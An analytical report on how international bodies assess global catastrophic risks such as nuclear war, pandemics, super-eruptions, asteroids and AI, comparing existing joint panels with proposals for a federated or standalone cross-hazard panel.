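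| Hazard | What Rhodes and Kemp found in 2019 | What has changed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | No international law on the most advanced systems | The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel in August 2025 |
| Nuclear war | Many treaties on prevention, little on coping with the effects | A UN panel on effects will report in 2027; New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 |
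| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | Broad coverage, but weak national capacities and little scientific review for the biological treaty | Stronger health regulations; a Pandemic Agreement not yet in force; the GPMB closing; no agreement yet on a scientific body for the biological treaty |
| Climate change | Wide coverage, but nothing for tipping points | The next IPCC assessment has a chapter on abrupt change |
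| Solar geoengineering | Almost no binding rules | Switzerland proposed a UN expert group in 2024 but withdrew the proposal |
| Asteroids | Good detection, little preparation for an impact | First formal warning in 2025; still no plan for food |
| Super-volcanic eruptions | Mainly expert networks | No new intergovernmental body |
| Unknown risks | No established arrangements | In 2024 governments asked the UN Secretary-General for protocols on responding to complex global shocks |

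Governments have filled some of the gaps, but always one subject at a time. They created a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution in June 2025 and are planning another on antimicrobial resistance.

This approach leaves out weaknesses that several hazards would expose. Food is the clearest example, since a large eruption, an asteroid impact and a nuclear war could all cut harvests worldwide. For someone planning food reserves, the useful figure is the chance that any of them happens. Take Cassidy and Mani's 1 in 6 per century for eruptions, about 1 in 5,000 for kilometre-sized asteroids (one every 500,000 years, a lower rate than the Palermo formula gives), and an illustrative 1 in 1,000 per year for a nuclear war, which comes to about 9.5% per century. If the three are independent, then:

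chance of at least one = 1 − (0.833 × 0.9998 × 0.905) ≈ 25% per century

With Rhodes and Kemp's lower figure for super-eruptions, the total is about 10%, most of it from the assumed chance of war. Both results are too high if some of these events would not cool the planet enough to matter. A planner would still want such a total, but none of the seven bodies is responsible for producing one.

Chain effects are also hard to assign to a single-hazard body. Sundaram and Mani describe a 2021 study, which Mani led, of "pinch points" where volcanoes lie close to shipping lanes and submarine cables. An eruption there could disrupt global trade and communications even if it were far smaller than a super-eruption. A volcanologist might call the eruption moderate, and an economist might never have considered it. Sundaram and Mani also cite research on latent risks, which become dangerous only after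 something else has gone wrong. For example, a country that relies on imported fertiliser may be safe until a war closes the ports.

Unknown risks are the hardest to assign. Rhodes and Kemp note that some national governments regularly run exercises to spot new threats, and suggest that an international mechanism could combine the results. They give higher priority to general preparedness, because it would help with known hazards too. Existing systems may also detect an unknown hazard through its effects, for example when doctors report unusual illnesses before anyone knows the cause.

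## How have joint assessment bodies worked?

Estimating the combined chance of a worldwide food shortage requires several organisations to work together. UN agencies have worked jointly on marine pollution since 1969 and on the links between human, animal and environmental health since 2021, though neither effort focuses on global catastrophes. In 2011 scientists proposed an international panel on natural disasters, but no government would back it.

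### Ten sponsors and one ocean

In the late 1960s, separate UN bodies dealt with shipping, fisheries, weather and ocean science, and all of them had some interest in marine pollution. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a committee of agency heads concluded that the UN needed advice from scientists independent of industry, institutions and governments. The agencies set up the Joint Group of Experts on the Scientific Aspects of Marine Environmental Protection (GESAMP), partly to avoid duplicating one another's work. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping, administers it.

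GESAMP's *Science for a sustainable ocean* lists ten sponsors. The newest, the International Seabed Authority, joined in 2018. WHO sponsored the group in the early 2000s but is no longer listed, so a joint body can survive losing a partner. The sponsors appoint the experts, 13 of them in October 2025, and governments have no seats.

The group does much of its work at the request of its sponsors. It can also raise new problems itself, and its October 2025 session covered ocean darkening and the risks of ammonia as a ship fuel, according to CIESM (2025), a marine science commission that took part. The sponsors cover the costs, and a full study generally goes ahead only if at least one of them will pay for it.

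GESAMP's hazard ratings for chemicals that ships carry show how such a group can become indispensable. Its experts rate each substance on properties such as its toxicity to fish and whether it builds up in living things. IMO uses the ratings to assign each substance a pollution category under MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. The category determines what residue a tanker's crew may discharge into the sea after washing out the tanks. Few of the assessments described so far lead so directly to a binding rule.

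The group had more trouble with broad questions. It wrote four assessments of the state of the world's oceans, but in 1999 governments on the UN Commission on Sustainable Development asked its sponsors to make it more effective and find a way for it to interact with governments' own scientists. The sponsors commissioned an independent review, which in 2001 strongly recommended keeping the group but making sweeping changes to its methods, its products and how it delivered them, according to FAO. The next year the UN General Assembly asked for proposals for a separate, regular assessment of the marine environment. This became the World Ocean Assessment, which governments oversee and which was first published in 2015. Governments seem to have accepted advice on what tankers may discharge from experts they had not chosen, but wanted more control over an assessment of the whole ocean.

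GESAMP has also published statements on marine geoengineering, meaning large-scale interventions in the ocean to counter climate change (GESAMP, 2025). Geoengineering has no international assessor of its own, so these statements are some evidence that a joint group can take on a subject that no single agency covers.

### Four agencies and a definition

One Health is the idea that the health of people, animals and ecosystems is interdependent, so the authorities responsible for each should work together. The idea became more prominent after COVID-19. *The One Health High-Level Expert Panel (OHHLEP)*, a post on the panel's first term, describes how FAO, the UN Environment Programme, WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health created the panel in 2021 to advise them.

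WHO hosts the panel's secretariat, which serves all four agencies. The agencies do not appear to publish a separate budget for the panel, so outsiders cannot easily tell who pays for what. The agencies chose 29 experts for the panel's second term, from April 2024 to April 2026. The panel follows a workplan, and one aim of its February 2025 meeting was to bring its work closer to the agencies' joint objectives, according to WHO's *3rd Meeting of the One Health High-Level Expert Panel of Term II* (2025). The experts can therefore influence the topics, but within a programme that the agencies set.

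The panel's best-known product is a definition of One Health. The four agencies adopted it in 2021, and the Pandemic Agreement of 2025 uses similar wording. The definition gave diplomats who disagreed about money and vaccines a starting text that all the relevant agencies had already accepted. But a government gives up very little by agreeing to a definition. In 2023 the panel also gave the agencies an opinion on the bird flu spreading among animals worldwide and appraised how ready they were to respond. It is harder to identify a decision that this advice changed.

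The One Health panel does not appear to have had an outside review like GESAMP's. *Evaluation of Independent and Intergovernmental Panels in Animal Health* (2025) offers some criteria for one, including independence, transparency, responsiveness and a mix of disciplines. The panel would do well on its mix of disciplines but less well on independence, since its only formal audience is the four agencies that appoint it. It did publish a paper in September 2026 on what helps and hinders the agencies' joint plan. The members' term should have ended by then, so it is unclear who will check whether the agencies act on the advice.

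### The disaster panel that found no champion

The International Union of Geodesy and Geophysics (IUGG) brings together scientists who study the Earth, including earthquakes and volcanoes. In September 2011 its delegation asked the general assembly of the International Council for Science (ICSU), the worldwide body for scientific unions and academies, to support an intergovernmental panel on disaster risk, modelled on the IPCC. The panel would have reported every two years on how disaster risks were changing in each country and worldwide.

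The resolution failed on procedural grounds. The assembly referred the idea to ICSU's executive board, which asked the scientific committee of Integrated Research on Disaster Risk (IRDR), a research programme that ICSU co-sponsored, to look into it. IRDR's *Possible development of an Intergovernmental Platform for the Assessment of Disaster Risk* describes what followed.

IRDR's committee had been discussing its own global assessment since November 2010, ten months before IUGG's resolution. The project, known as AIRDR, had a work plan and a budget, and would review the state of research on disaster risk in time for the UN's new disaster framework in 2015. In May 2012 the committee noted that IUGG's proposal was very similar in substance to AIRDR. It also expected an intergovernmental panel to be slow to create and much more expensive, and to need at least one government to champion it and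 a UN agency to carry it forward.

The committee had a stake in the outcome, since the panel would have competed with its own project for money and attention, and the study suggested that IRDR could be the principal actor in any new process. The two proposals also had different purposes, as AIRDR would have assessed the research, while IUGG wanted a panel that told governments what to do about the hazards. But the committee was right about the politics. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, liked the idea and sounded out several member states. They were interested, but none would commit to supporting it.

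AIRDR did not do much better. It was still seeking funding in 2013, by which time Susan Cutter, one of its leaders, had begun reviewing the English-language literature. A 2015 review by Cutter and colleagues found that much of the research was less integrated than its name suggested, but the full global assessment does not appear to have followed. Governments adopted the Sendai Framework on disaster risk in 2015 without creating a panel. This proposal lacked champions like Ireland and New Zealand, which backed the nuclear war panel.

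### 302 hazards on one list

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, ICSU's successor, later took a more modest approach. They listed 302 hazards in eight types and wrote a profile of each, so that a health ministry and a weather service could use the same term for the same thing. They published the profiles in 2021.

Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, used the list to ask which hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe. They reviewed the literature, held two consultations and surveyed experts from groups linked to UNDRR, using 254 of the responses. The experts said whether particular hazards could escalate, and the researchers ranked the hazards by how many of those who answered agreed. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could escalate. For flash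 floods the split was 38 to 39. The ten hazards with the most agreement were:

| Type | Hazards on the list | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 88 | Deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, harmful algal blooms |
| Weather and water | 60 | None |
| Technological | 53 | Nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, hazards of internet-connected devices |
| Geological | 35 | Volcanic gases and aerosols |
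| Chemical | 25 | None |
| Environmental | 24 | None |
| Extraterrestrial | 9 | None |
| Societal | 8 | International armed conflict, environmental damage from conflict |

Respondents also pointed out that climate change and AI were missing from the profiles, so Stauffer and colleagues discussed them separately as forces that can worsen many other hazards.

The ranking is a weak guide to which hazards are worst. The researchers dropped any hazard with fewer than five responses, but five could be enough to reach the top. If only 60% of experts thought that a hazard could escalate, five experts picked at random would all say so about 8% of the time (0.6^5), and the list has 302 hazards. Chance may therefore help explain why algal blooms made the top ten. Radiation is also there, although UNSCEAR's reviews give little reason to think that a reactor accident could kill on a catastrophic scale.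 Asteroids are missing, perhaps because too few people answered about them, although astronomers agree that a large one could cause a catastrophe.

The recommendations depend less on the exact ranking. Stauffer and colleagues advised governments to look for "circuit-breaker" actions that would stop a disaster from spreading, add them to existing contingency plans and test them. They thought central parts of government should handle catastrophic risks because disaster agencies already have enough to do. They also called for the responsible organisations to analyse risks and plan together, but did not specify a body to do this. The group included Lara Mani and Lalitha Sundaram, who wrote the 2025 review of gaps in governance, so the two documents are not independent.

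### The UN Global Risk Report

The UN Secretary-General's office has tried to cover all the major risks at once by asking people about them. For the first Global Risk Report, the United Nations (2024) collected more than 100 risks from over 40 earlier reports. Researchers at the University of Denver assessed them, and UN officials settled on 28. Volcanoes are part of "natural hazard risks", and asteroids are listed in the same entry as solar flares.

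Between February and May 2024 the UN surveyed officials, businesses, civil society groups and risk experts, and kept 1,111 of 1,786 responses. Each person rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how likely each risk was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050 and how severe the harm would be. The UN combined the two ratings into an importance score. It also asked each respondent about five risks, chosen at random for that person, and how well international institutions could identify, reduce and mitigate them, so each risk received no more than about 200 answers.

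Climate change inaction scored highest, at 37.2, and events in space scored lowest, at 23.4. The scores look like products of the two ratings, with a maximum of 49. If so, the method favours moderate, likely harms over extreme, unlikely ones. A risk with a likelihood of 7 and a severity of 4 scores 28, the same as one with a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 7. The scale also cannot show that one risk is 1,000 times as probable as another, because the highest rating is only seven times the lowest.

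Respondents gave institutions their lowest rating, 3.8 out of 7, for identifying events in space, although the asteroid networks probably identify their hazard better than any other body in this comparison. Solar flares, which are also events in space, may have lowered the score, but some respondents probably had not heard of the networks.

The UN had planned to publish the results before a summit in September 2024, but released them only in mid-2025. The Secretary-General responded with a task team on misinformation, a risk that ranked third for importance and had one of the lowest scores for preparedness. He also promised a second report by the end of 2026.

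The UN survey, which had about 1,300 respondents in 155 countries, came out on 15 September 2026. Respondents still rated climate inaction the most important risk, though many headlines were about war, including allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a reprint of the UN's news story. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) reports that war rose 16 places in the ranking of how soon people expected each risk. Thirty-six percent expected a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within a year, and 76% within seven years.

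The United Nations found in a survey that the perceived importance of pandemics and other biological risks had fallen more than that of any other risk. A panel that set its priorities by this survey would have given pandemics lower priority in the same year as the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's last warning and a major Ebola outbreak.

Some of the change may also come from differences in who answered. In 2024, 46% of respondents were in Europe and North America, and the ranking for Oceania was based on 27 people. The UN describes the results as perceptions, not predictions. They can still show where people are likely to be indifferent to a warning, which a body like the GPMB would have wanted to know in 2019.

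### Money and the choice of topics

Agreeing on a shared vocabulary is the easiest part of joint work, and the vocabulary has the most effect when somebody needs it. Treaty negotiators needed a definition of One Health, and IMO needs a rating for every chemical that tankers carry in bulk. The 302 hazard profiles are far more detailed than the One Health definition, but they don't require any government or agency to assess the hazards they describe.

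A lead agency seems closer to essential. IMO and WHO keep their groups running between meetings, whereas UNESCO encouraged the disaster panel but did not take it on. However, the host's concerns may come to dominate the group's work. The most influential work of GESAMP, which IMO hosts, is about ships.

GESAMP may raise any new marine problem, but that right is of little use if no sponsor will fund the study. The arrangement works for tanker chemicals because a regulator needs the answer. Studies of extreme outcomes seldom have such a user. For nuclear war, FAO would care about harvests, WMO about the cooling and WHO about the sick, and each might pay to study its own part. None has much reason to pay for a study of the whole chain from war to famine, although most of the deaths could come from the links between the parts. The Secretary-General could cover all 28 risks in one report without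 waiting for an agency to ask, but a survey costs far less than an assessment.

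## Should a cross-hazard panel federate existing bodies or stand alone?

A cross-hazard panel would study catastrophes from their causes to their final casualties, which no existing organisation has much reason to fund. It could stand alone, with its own authors, governing body and reports, or governments could build it as a federation of existing bodies. There is a detailed published design for a standalone panel, but only partial proposals for a federated one, most of them written with environmental treaties or AI in mind.

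### The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks

*The Lancet* published a call for a single world institute for risk evaluation as early as 2005. Bressler and Alstott (2023) give the most detailed design so far in *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)*. They would limit the panel to risks that could make civilisation collapse worldwide or kill everyone, which is stricter than the usual threshold of killing 10% of the world's population. By their figures, the Black Death killed about 13% but would not qualify because civilisation did not collapse everywhere.

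The UN General Assembly would create the panel by resolution. Each participating country would send one delegate to an assembly. The assembly would hold a large meeting every five years and a shorter one every year, and vote remotely in between. The delegates would elect the panel's leaders, with places reserved for both rich and developing countries.

Bressler and Alstott sketch two working groups. One would assess individual hazards, such as nuclear weapons, pandemics, AI, asteroids and super-volcanoes. The other would study questions common to many hazards, including how to forecast rare events, how failures spread between systems and how to make infrastructure more resilient. Each group would publish reports as it finished them and summarise them all at the end of a five-year cycle. Volunteers would write the reports from published research, with help from five to ten paid staff per group.

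Every hazard report would have the same structure, covering the science, then the scope, timing and likelihood of direct and indirect harm, and then ways to prevent or reduce it. This may be the best feature of the design, because readers could compare an asteroid with a pandemic point by point, and every report would have to address likelihood, which the UN's nuclear war panel and the OPCW's scientific board leave out.

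Unlike the IPCC, the panel would not have to seek consensus. Authors would report where experts agree, where they disagree and how uncertain they are, and could describe outcomes that most experts consider unlikely. This suits a disputed subject like nuclear winter.

Governments would still have a lot of control over the text. Delegates would endorse the main findings as a whole, as a fair account of what researchers know, but they would vote on every line of the summary for policymakers, including its recommendations. Each line would need the support of 90% of delegates, as would the decision to write a report.

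If all 193 UN members voted, 20 of them could block a topic or a sentence. At the IPCC, a single determined government can hold up a sentence for days, so this would be a real improvement. But NATO has 32 members and the African Union more than 50, so a large bloc could still stop whatever it disliked. Past votes on related subjects suggest what would get through:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Support, ignoring abstentions | Support, counting abstentions |
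|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel on nuclear war, December 2024 | 136 | 3 | 29 | 98% | 81% |
| OPCW decision on aerosols that make people unconscious, 2021 | 85 | 10 | 33 | 89% | 66% |
| UN declaration on pandemics, 2026 | 153 | 3 | 2 | 98% | 97% |

Under a 90% rule, the nuclear war panel would pass if abstentions were excluded and fail if they were counted. The OPCW decision would fail either way, though only narrowly if abstentions were excluded. The rule would therefore stop one or two hostile governments from blocking a report, but not a sizeable minority with a shared interest, and most of the difficult subjects have such a minority.

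Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2019), in *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, also argue for a permanent body. It would be technical, at arm's length from governments, and free to publish its own reports, with a possible sub-group for each risk. Its methods would come partly from the insurance industry, which works largely from records of past losses. Such records are plentiful for storms but do not exist for nuclear war. The body is part of a much larger reform in which every country would pay the UN 0.1% of its national income, about $80 billion a year in total. This funding would free the experts from depending on donors, but governments would have to accept the larger reform first.

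### Three degrees of federation

A loose federation could share definitions and data, a tighter one could produce a joint report, and the tightest could have a small secretariat with its own budget to commission work. Nobody appears to have proposed these three options as a set.

Shared definitions and data have the most support, and some of the work is under way. The UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council began their common list of hazards in May 2019. The lack of agreed definitions had kept countries from reporting deaths and damage consistently and made it harder to build warning systems that cover several hazards, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *International Science Council, U.N. Office for Disaster Risk Reduction Issue Report*. The asteroid network was preparing its own definitions for the UN's glossary of hazards when Rhodes and Kemp surveyed the field. In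 Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University describes pooled data as one of four ways the UN handles risk. The UN collects the data and leaves the analysis to countries, which is inexpensive but means that nobody is required to draw a conclusion.

For a joint report, each body would nominate experts to write a single synthesis. Nobody seems to have proposed this for global catastrophic risk, but environmental bodies have tried something similar. In 2021 the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, sponsored a joint workshop on climate and biodiversity, though Bridgewater and Kim (2025) write in *Better use of the world's expertise in navigating the polycrisis* that the two bodies have remained "resolutely separate" since.

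Bridgewater and Kim want to bring existing scientific bodies together without merging them. They would revive a group in which the chairs of the biodiversity treaties' scientific advisory bodies used to meet, and add the leaders of the IPCC, IPBES, the new chemicals panel and the UN's Global Environment Outlook. The group would remove overlaps, identify what governments will need to know next and shape the direction of assessments, with the agreement of each body's member governments. Bridgewater and Kim think this would avoid a slow and damaging reorganisation. But the original group met only five times before it ran out of resources, and any federation that relies on busy people meeting voluntarily could have the same problem.

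A small secretariat would go further by commissioning chapters from the existing bodies, paying outside experts to cover what those bodies leave out, and editing the result. This design is also hypothetical, although two proposals support parts of it. Rhodes and Kemp (2024) recommend building up the UN's capacity for foresight and coordination on catastrophic risks. They also suggest that a UN-wide coordination body would be useful if action on one risk could make another worse. For instance, if governments were already spraying reflective particles to cool the planet, a large eruption would cool it further.

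The other proposal concerns AI. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Pouget, Dennis and colleagues conclude that no single institution can be fast, rigorous and broadly representative at once. They recommend two reports: a broad one from the UN, which governments would help write over several years, and a yearly one on the most advanced AI systems, written mainly by independent scientists. They suggest connecting the two through shared advisers or staff, observer seats and joint events, but warn that tying the reports too closely together could slow the independent one and make the UN's less inclusive. A cross-hazard secretariat that needed every member body's approval for each chapter would have the same problem.

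### A test case: the loss of sunlight

A nuclear war, a large eruption and an asteroid impact could each block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. Soot from burning cities could stay in the air for years, while the sulphur gas from an eruption turns into droplets that mostly fall out within one to three years. An asteroid would throw up dust and could start fires. For farmers, though, the three differ mainly in how cold it gets and for how long, so one study of harvests could cover all three.

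Several bodies already hold pieces of that study:

| Piece | Who holds it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Soot from a nuclear war | The UN's nuclear war panel | An owner after the panel reports in 2027 |
| Gas from an eruption | National observatories and an association that links 80 of them in 33 countries | An official body to assess the worldwide danger |
| Dust from an asteroid | The asteroid network, for the object's size and the chance of impact | An assessment of what happens to the sky afterwards |
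| Cooling | The IPCC, briefly, for eruptions | One comparison covering soot, sulphur and dust |
| Damage to the ozone layer | The ozone panels | A regular task of studying catastrophic cases |
| Harvests and food stocks | FAO | An assessment of several bad years in a row everywhere |
| Hunger in vulnerable countries | A joint classification system with five levels of severity | A view beyond the next several months |
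| Trade in food after a disaster | No body with this task | Nearly everything |
| The combined chance of any such event | No body with this task | Nearly everything |

An existing body can assess a relevant hazard without covering its catastrophic cases. The IPCC's 2021 summary judged it *likely* that at least one large explosive eruption would happen this century and cool the world for one to three years, but it was considering eruptions far smaller than one that could threaten civilisation. It included eruptions because one would temporarily hide part of the warming trend. A government planning food reserves would need to know about much worse cases.

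Pooled data would give a government a common scale for comparing hazards. The bodies could agree, for example, to express every scenario as the share of the world's normal harvest lost in each of the first five years. The nuclear war panel would then report a figure that FAO could use, and volcanologists could do the same for eruptions. But a planner would still have to combine the findings, which would be much easier for rich countries with large science ministries than for the food importers most at risk.

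A single joint report could explain what happens to food under a range of cold periods, whether caused by an asteroid, a volcano or nuclear war. FAO, the World Meteorological Organization, the asteroid network and the nuclear war panel could each nominate authors. The main weakness is the choice of authors. No official body is responsible for volcanoes, so nobody would nominate a volcanologist unless the organisers invited a scientific union. The nuclear war panel's experts would also have to join by 2027, before they disperse.

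A secretariat could hire a volcanologist and pay for a chapter on trade. The trade chapter might matter most, because the famine estimates for nuclear war assume that trade stops completely. An economist who studied how governments restrict food exports in bad years might change those estimates more than another climate model would.

A standalone panel would not necessarily produce a single assessment of the effects that several hazards share. In Bressler and Alstott's sketch, nuclear weapons, volcanoes and asteroids each get their own team, so three teams would write separate accounts of failed harvests and might use different assumptions about trade. The second working group could take on the loss of sunlight as a shared topic, but its reports would have no fixed structure and its list of suggested topics does not include food. A report would probably take about two years from the vote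 on its topic, including roughly one year for drafting, several months for expert review and two months for delegates' comments.

The panel could organise some of its work around the systems people depend on. Sundaram and Mani describe a 2018 scheme by Shahar Avin and colleagues that classifies catastrophes by which critical system fails, how the harm spreads around the world and why people fail to prevent or limit it. Under that scheme, a team on food would study every cause of a lost harvest.

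A team of this kind could also ask whether one disaster makes another more likely. Take Cassidy and Mani's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance per century of a civilisation-threatening eruption, and an illustrative chance of nuclear war of 1 in 1,000 a year. If the two are unrelated, the chance of an eruption followed by a war within five years is:

1/6 × (1 − 0.999^5) ≈ 0.08% per century

Suppose that hunger and closed borders after the eruption raised the yearly chance of war to 1 in 100 for those five years:

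1/6 × (1 − 0.99^5) ≈ 0.8% per century

If famine made war ten times as likely, the chance of both happening would be ten times what it would be if the two risks were independent. Nobody knows whether famine would raise the risk of war that much, and no existing body is responsible for studying the question.

### Cost, speed and survival

The table compares the designs on six counts. The entries are judgements, since none of the designs exists.

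| | Shared data | Joint report | Small secretariat | Standalone panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest | Low, mostly experts' time | Moderate | Highest |
| Speed | Fast to start, but no conclusions | Perhaps two years, once | Could answer urgent questions first | Years to set up |
| Legitimacy | Borrowed from the members | Borrowed from the members | Partly borrowed | Has to be earned, but governments would have votes |
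| Extreme outcomes | Only those the members study | Depends on who is nominated | Can be commissioned | The panel's whole purpose |
| Interactions between hazards | Left to the reader | Covered once | Covered if the money allows | Covered if teams are not divided by hazard |
| If a member body closes | The data stop | Its authors may be lost | Outside experts can replace it | Little direct effect |

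Bressler and Alstott expect the panel to have a small budget and point to the IPCC's, which was about $4.5 million a year in 2016. A new panel with 10 to 20 staff in its working groups would still compete with existing bodies for funding. *Multilateral Effectiveness in a Shifting Landscape*, by MOPAN, a network of governments that reviews international organisations, found budget cuts of 11% to 30% for 2025–27 at several UN entities, and over 50% in some cases. Even UNSCEAR has struggled to fill its posts.

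The design also leaves each working group's staff dependent on the two or three rich countries with seats on its board. If one of them lost interest or disliked a draft, the group could lose its support team. A levy on all members would be safer, though governments are slow to agree to new levies.

A standalone panel would take longer to start work than its report schedule suggests. Governments decided in March 2022 to create a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, but agreed on its founding document only in June 2025. Stakeholder Forum's *Science Bodies for the Triple Planetary Crisis* (2026) dates its first plenary session to 2–6 February 2026, nearly four years after the decision to create it. By contrast, Britain launched an international report on advanced AI with 28 countries and the EU in November 2023, and an interim version was ready by May 2024. Pouget and colleagues credit the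 report with achieving much quickly, but note that only a few dozen mostly rich countries took part and that the chair had full editorial control.

A federation is more vulnerable than a standalone panel when an existing body closes. Of the seven bodies in this comparison, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board is closing this year and the nuclear war panel should finish next year, so a federation founded today would soon lose its pandemic monitor and its nuclear experts. GESAMP, the UN's joint group on marine pollution, could continue without WHO because it had many other sponsors, but a catastrophe federation would have only one member for most hazards and would need money to replace any it lost.

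On these grounds, the small secretariat looks like the best first step, provided that it has its own funds and can publish without its members' permission. Otherwise it would be little better than the chairs' group that met five times. The standalone panel would be stronger on extreme outcomes and would probably last longer, so the case for it improves if governments are willing to put several years and some political effort into it.

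### Duplication, caution, blind spots and politics

Each of the designs could duplicate existing work. Bridgewater and Kim give the example of the UN's desertification treaty, which published its first Global Land Outlook at the same time as IPBES's assessment of land degradation. They describe the treaties' regular outlook reports as "zombie activity". A standalone panel that wrote about climate change would face the same complaint from the IPCC. Bressler and Alstott reply that their panel would cover only how a hazard could lead to global collapse or make another catastrophe worse. That division is reasonable, and the IPCC has left much of that ground uncovered. Duplication can also be useful. Three centres tracked the asteroid 2024 YR4 separately and could check one another's results.

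Governance is harder to share. UNEP (2023) reviewed five arrangements that connect science and policy, including the IPCC and the ozone panels. Each had a decision-making body, at least one oversight body, other supporting bodies and a secretariat. A standalone panel would need its own set of these, even if its assessments repeated no existing work.

Another objection is that any text governments approve will be weakened until all of them can accept it. Pouget and colleagues note the accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions to reach a political compromise. Supporters of a catastrophe panel concede that its findings might be more cautious than those of a single country, but think it would still be useful to know what nearly all governments accept. National assessments can then go further. Sundaram and Mani point to a 2022 US law that requires disaster planners to consider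 global catastrophic risks. RAND, an American research organisation, published the resulting assessment in 2024, covering six hazards in one report.

A cautious summary is a more serious fault in a panel whose main subject is the worst case than it would be elsewhere. Delegates accepted the IPCC's warning about 2 metres of sea-level rise, which blamed nobody, but a sentence about accidents in nuclear command systems would identify particular countries. It would probably be safest for experts to publish their own text and for governments to respond in writing, as the OPCW's Director-General does with his Scientific Advisory Board. A federation could adopt this rule more easily than a body with an assembly that expects to vote.

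A federated panel would also carry over the gaps in its members' work. Net Zero Investor's *Researchers say IPCC should report on catastrophic climate change* quotes a 2022 paper's criticism that none of the IPCC's 14 special reports had covered extreme or catastrophic climate change. A joint report that took its climate chapter from the IPCC would start with that gap. The UN's attention to existential risks is also uneven. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN's digital library and found that 67 of 97 mentions of existential risks were about nuclear war.

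Standing alone would solve only part of this. Bressler and Alstott's panel would review published research without doing any of its own, and they expect it to draw on some of the same experts as the IPCC and WHO. If nobody has modelled trade after an eruption, the panel would have nothing on the subject to review. The specialist literature also comes mostly from two countries. In a search for English-language academic work on existential risk and global catastrophic risk, Sundaram and Mani found that authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8% of it and authors in Africa for 1.1%. A panel staffed from that field would struggle to persuade most of the world that it spoke for them. Reserving leadership places for developing countries would help, but the panel would still be summarising the same literature. A federation could recruit through bodies such as FAO and WHO, whose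 networks are much wider.

The last objection to an IPCC-style design is that voters increasingly distrust scientists and international institutions. Critics argue that a global panel on catastrophic risk could therefore make the subject as divisive as climate change, in which case national efforts might be more persuasive. Defenders answer that the IPCC was a target of polarisation and did not cause it, and that IPBES, founded in 2012 on a similar model, has not divided people over biodiversity. Critics reply that IPBES is weak evidence because few American voters have an opinion on biodiversity at all. The critics seem to be right on this point, since pandemics and AI are much closer to national politics, as the dispute over this year's UN declaration on pandemics showed.

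A federation would be somewhat harder to discredit because it would have no single famous report for opponents to attack, and each hazard would still have its own experts to defend the findings. But it would also attract less attention, and governments easily overlook a body they don't have to answer, as happened with the 2019 pandemic warning.

### The new panels on AI, chemicals and drug resistance

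Governments kept creating single-subject panels while these ideas remained proposals. Besides the panel on chemicals, there is now an International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025 after a negotiation led by Costa Rica and Spain that Global Observatory calls arduous. It will assess the risks, opportunities and impacts of AI every year. In 2024 governments also asked the four agencies behind the One Health panel to set up an independent panel on evidence about drug-resistant infections, which a UN coordination group had proposed in 2019.

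Most of these designs draw on the IPCC. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (Hughes, 2025) notes that it was a model for the biodiversity body, that researchers and negotiators looked to it when designing the chemicals body, and that some people want an equivalent for digital technology. The model may not transfer well to health. *Lessons learnt from other scientific panels on human health* (2025) reports that earlier health panels offer few lessons and that the drug-resistance panel has to find a place in a crowded field. More panels may follow. United Nations University (2025) lists synthetic biology, quantum computing and space technology among the fields that are advancing fast, and says well-designed scientific panels may help governments manage such advances.

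Governments appear quite willing to create scientific bodies, even with tight budgets, but each time they have supported a subject with its own ministries, companies and campaigners. Global catastrophic risk has few of these. When geophysicists proposed a panel on natural disasters in 2011, no government would sponsor it. The proposed panel on pandemics, which health ministries can advocate for, may have better prospects than a panel on all catastrophic risks.

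Each of the new panels gives a federation another source of experts, and the AI panel fills what was probably the largest gap. They also make a standalone panel harder to justify to a finance ministry, which will ask why it should pay for AI experts twice. But none of the three has catastrophe as its main task. The AI panel must cover benefits as well as risks for 193 countries with different priorities, and Pouget and colleagues feared that a UN process this broad would dilute attention to the most advanced systems. A federation that relied on the AI panel alone for its AI chapter could get only a few pages on extreme outcomes.

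Connecting these bodies would be cheapest when governments write their mandates. A single clause could require a new panel to use common definitions, share its data and nominate authors for joint reports, and it would cost almost nothing until someone organised a joint report. The AI and chemicals panels already have their founding texts, so the next opportunity is the scientific body for the Biological Weapons Convention. Negotiators will discuss that body again next week, though they may not want another clause to negotiate.
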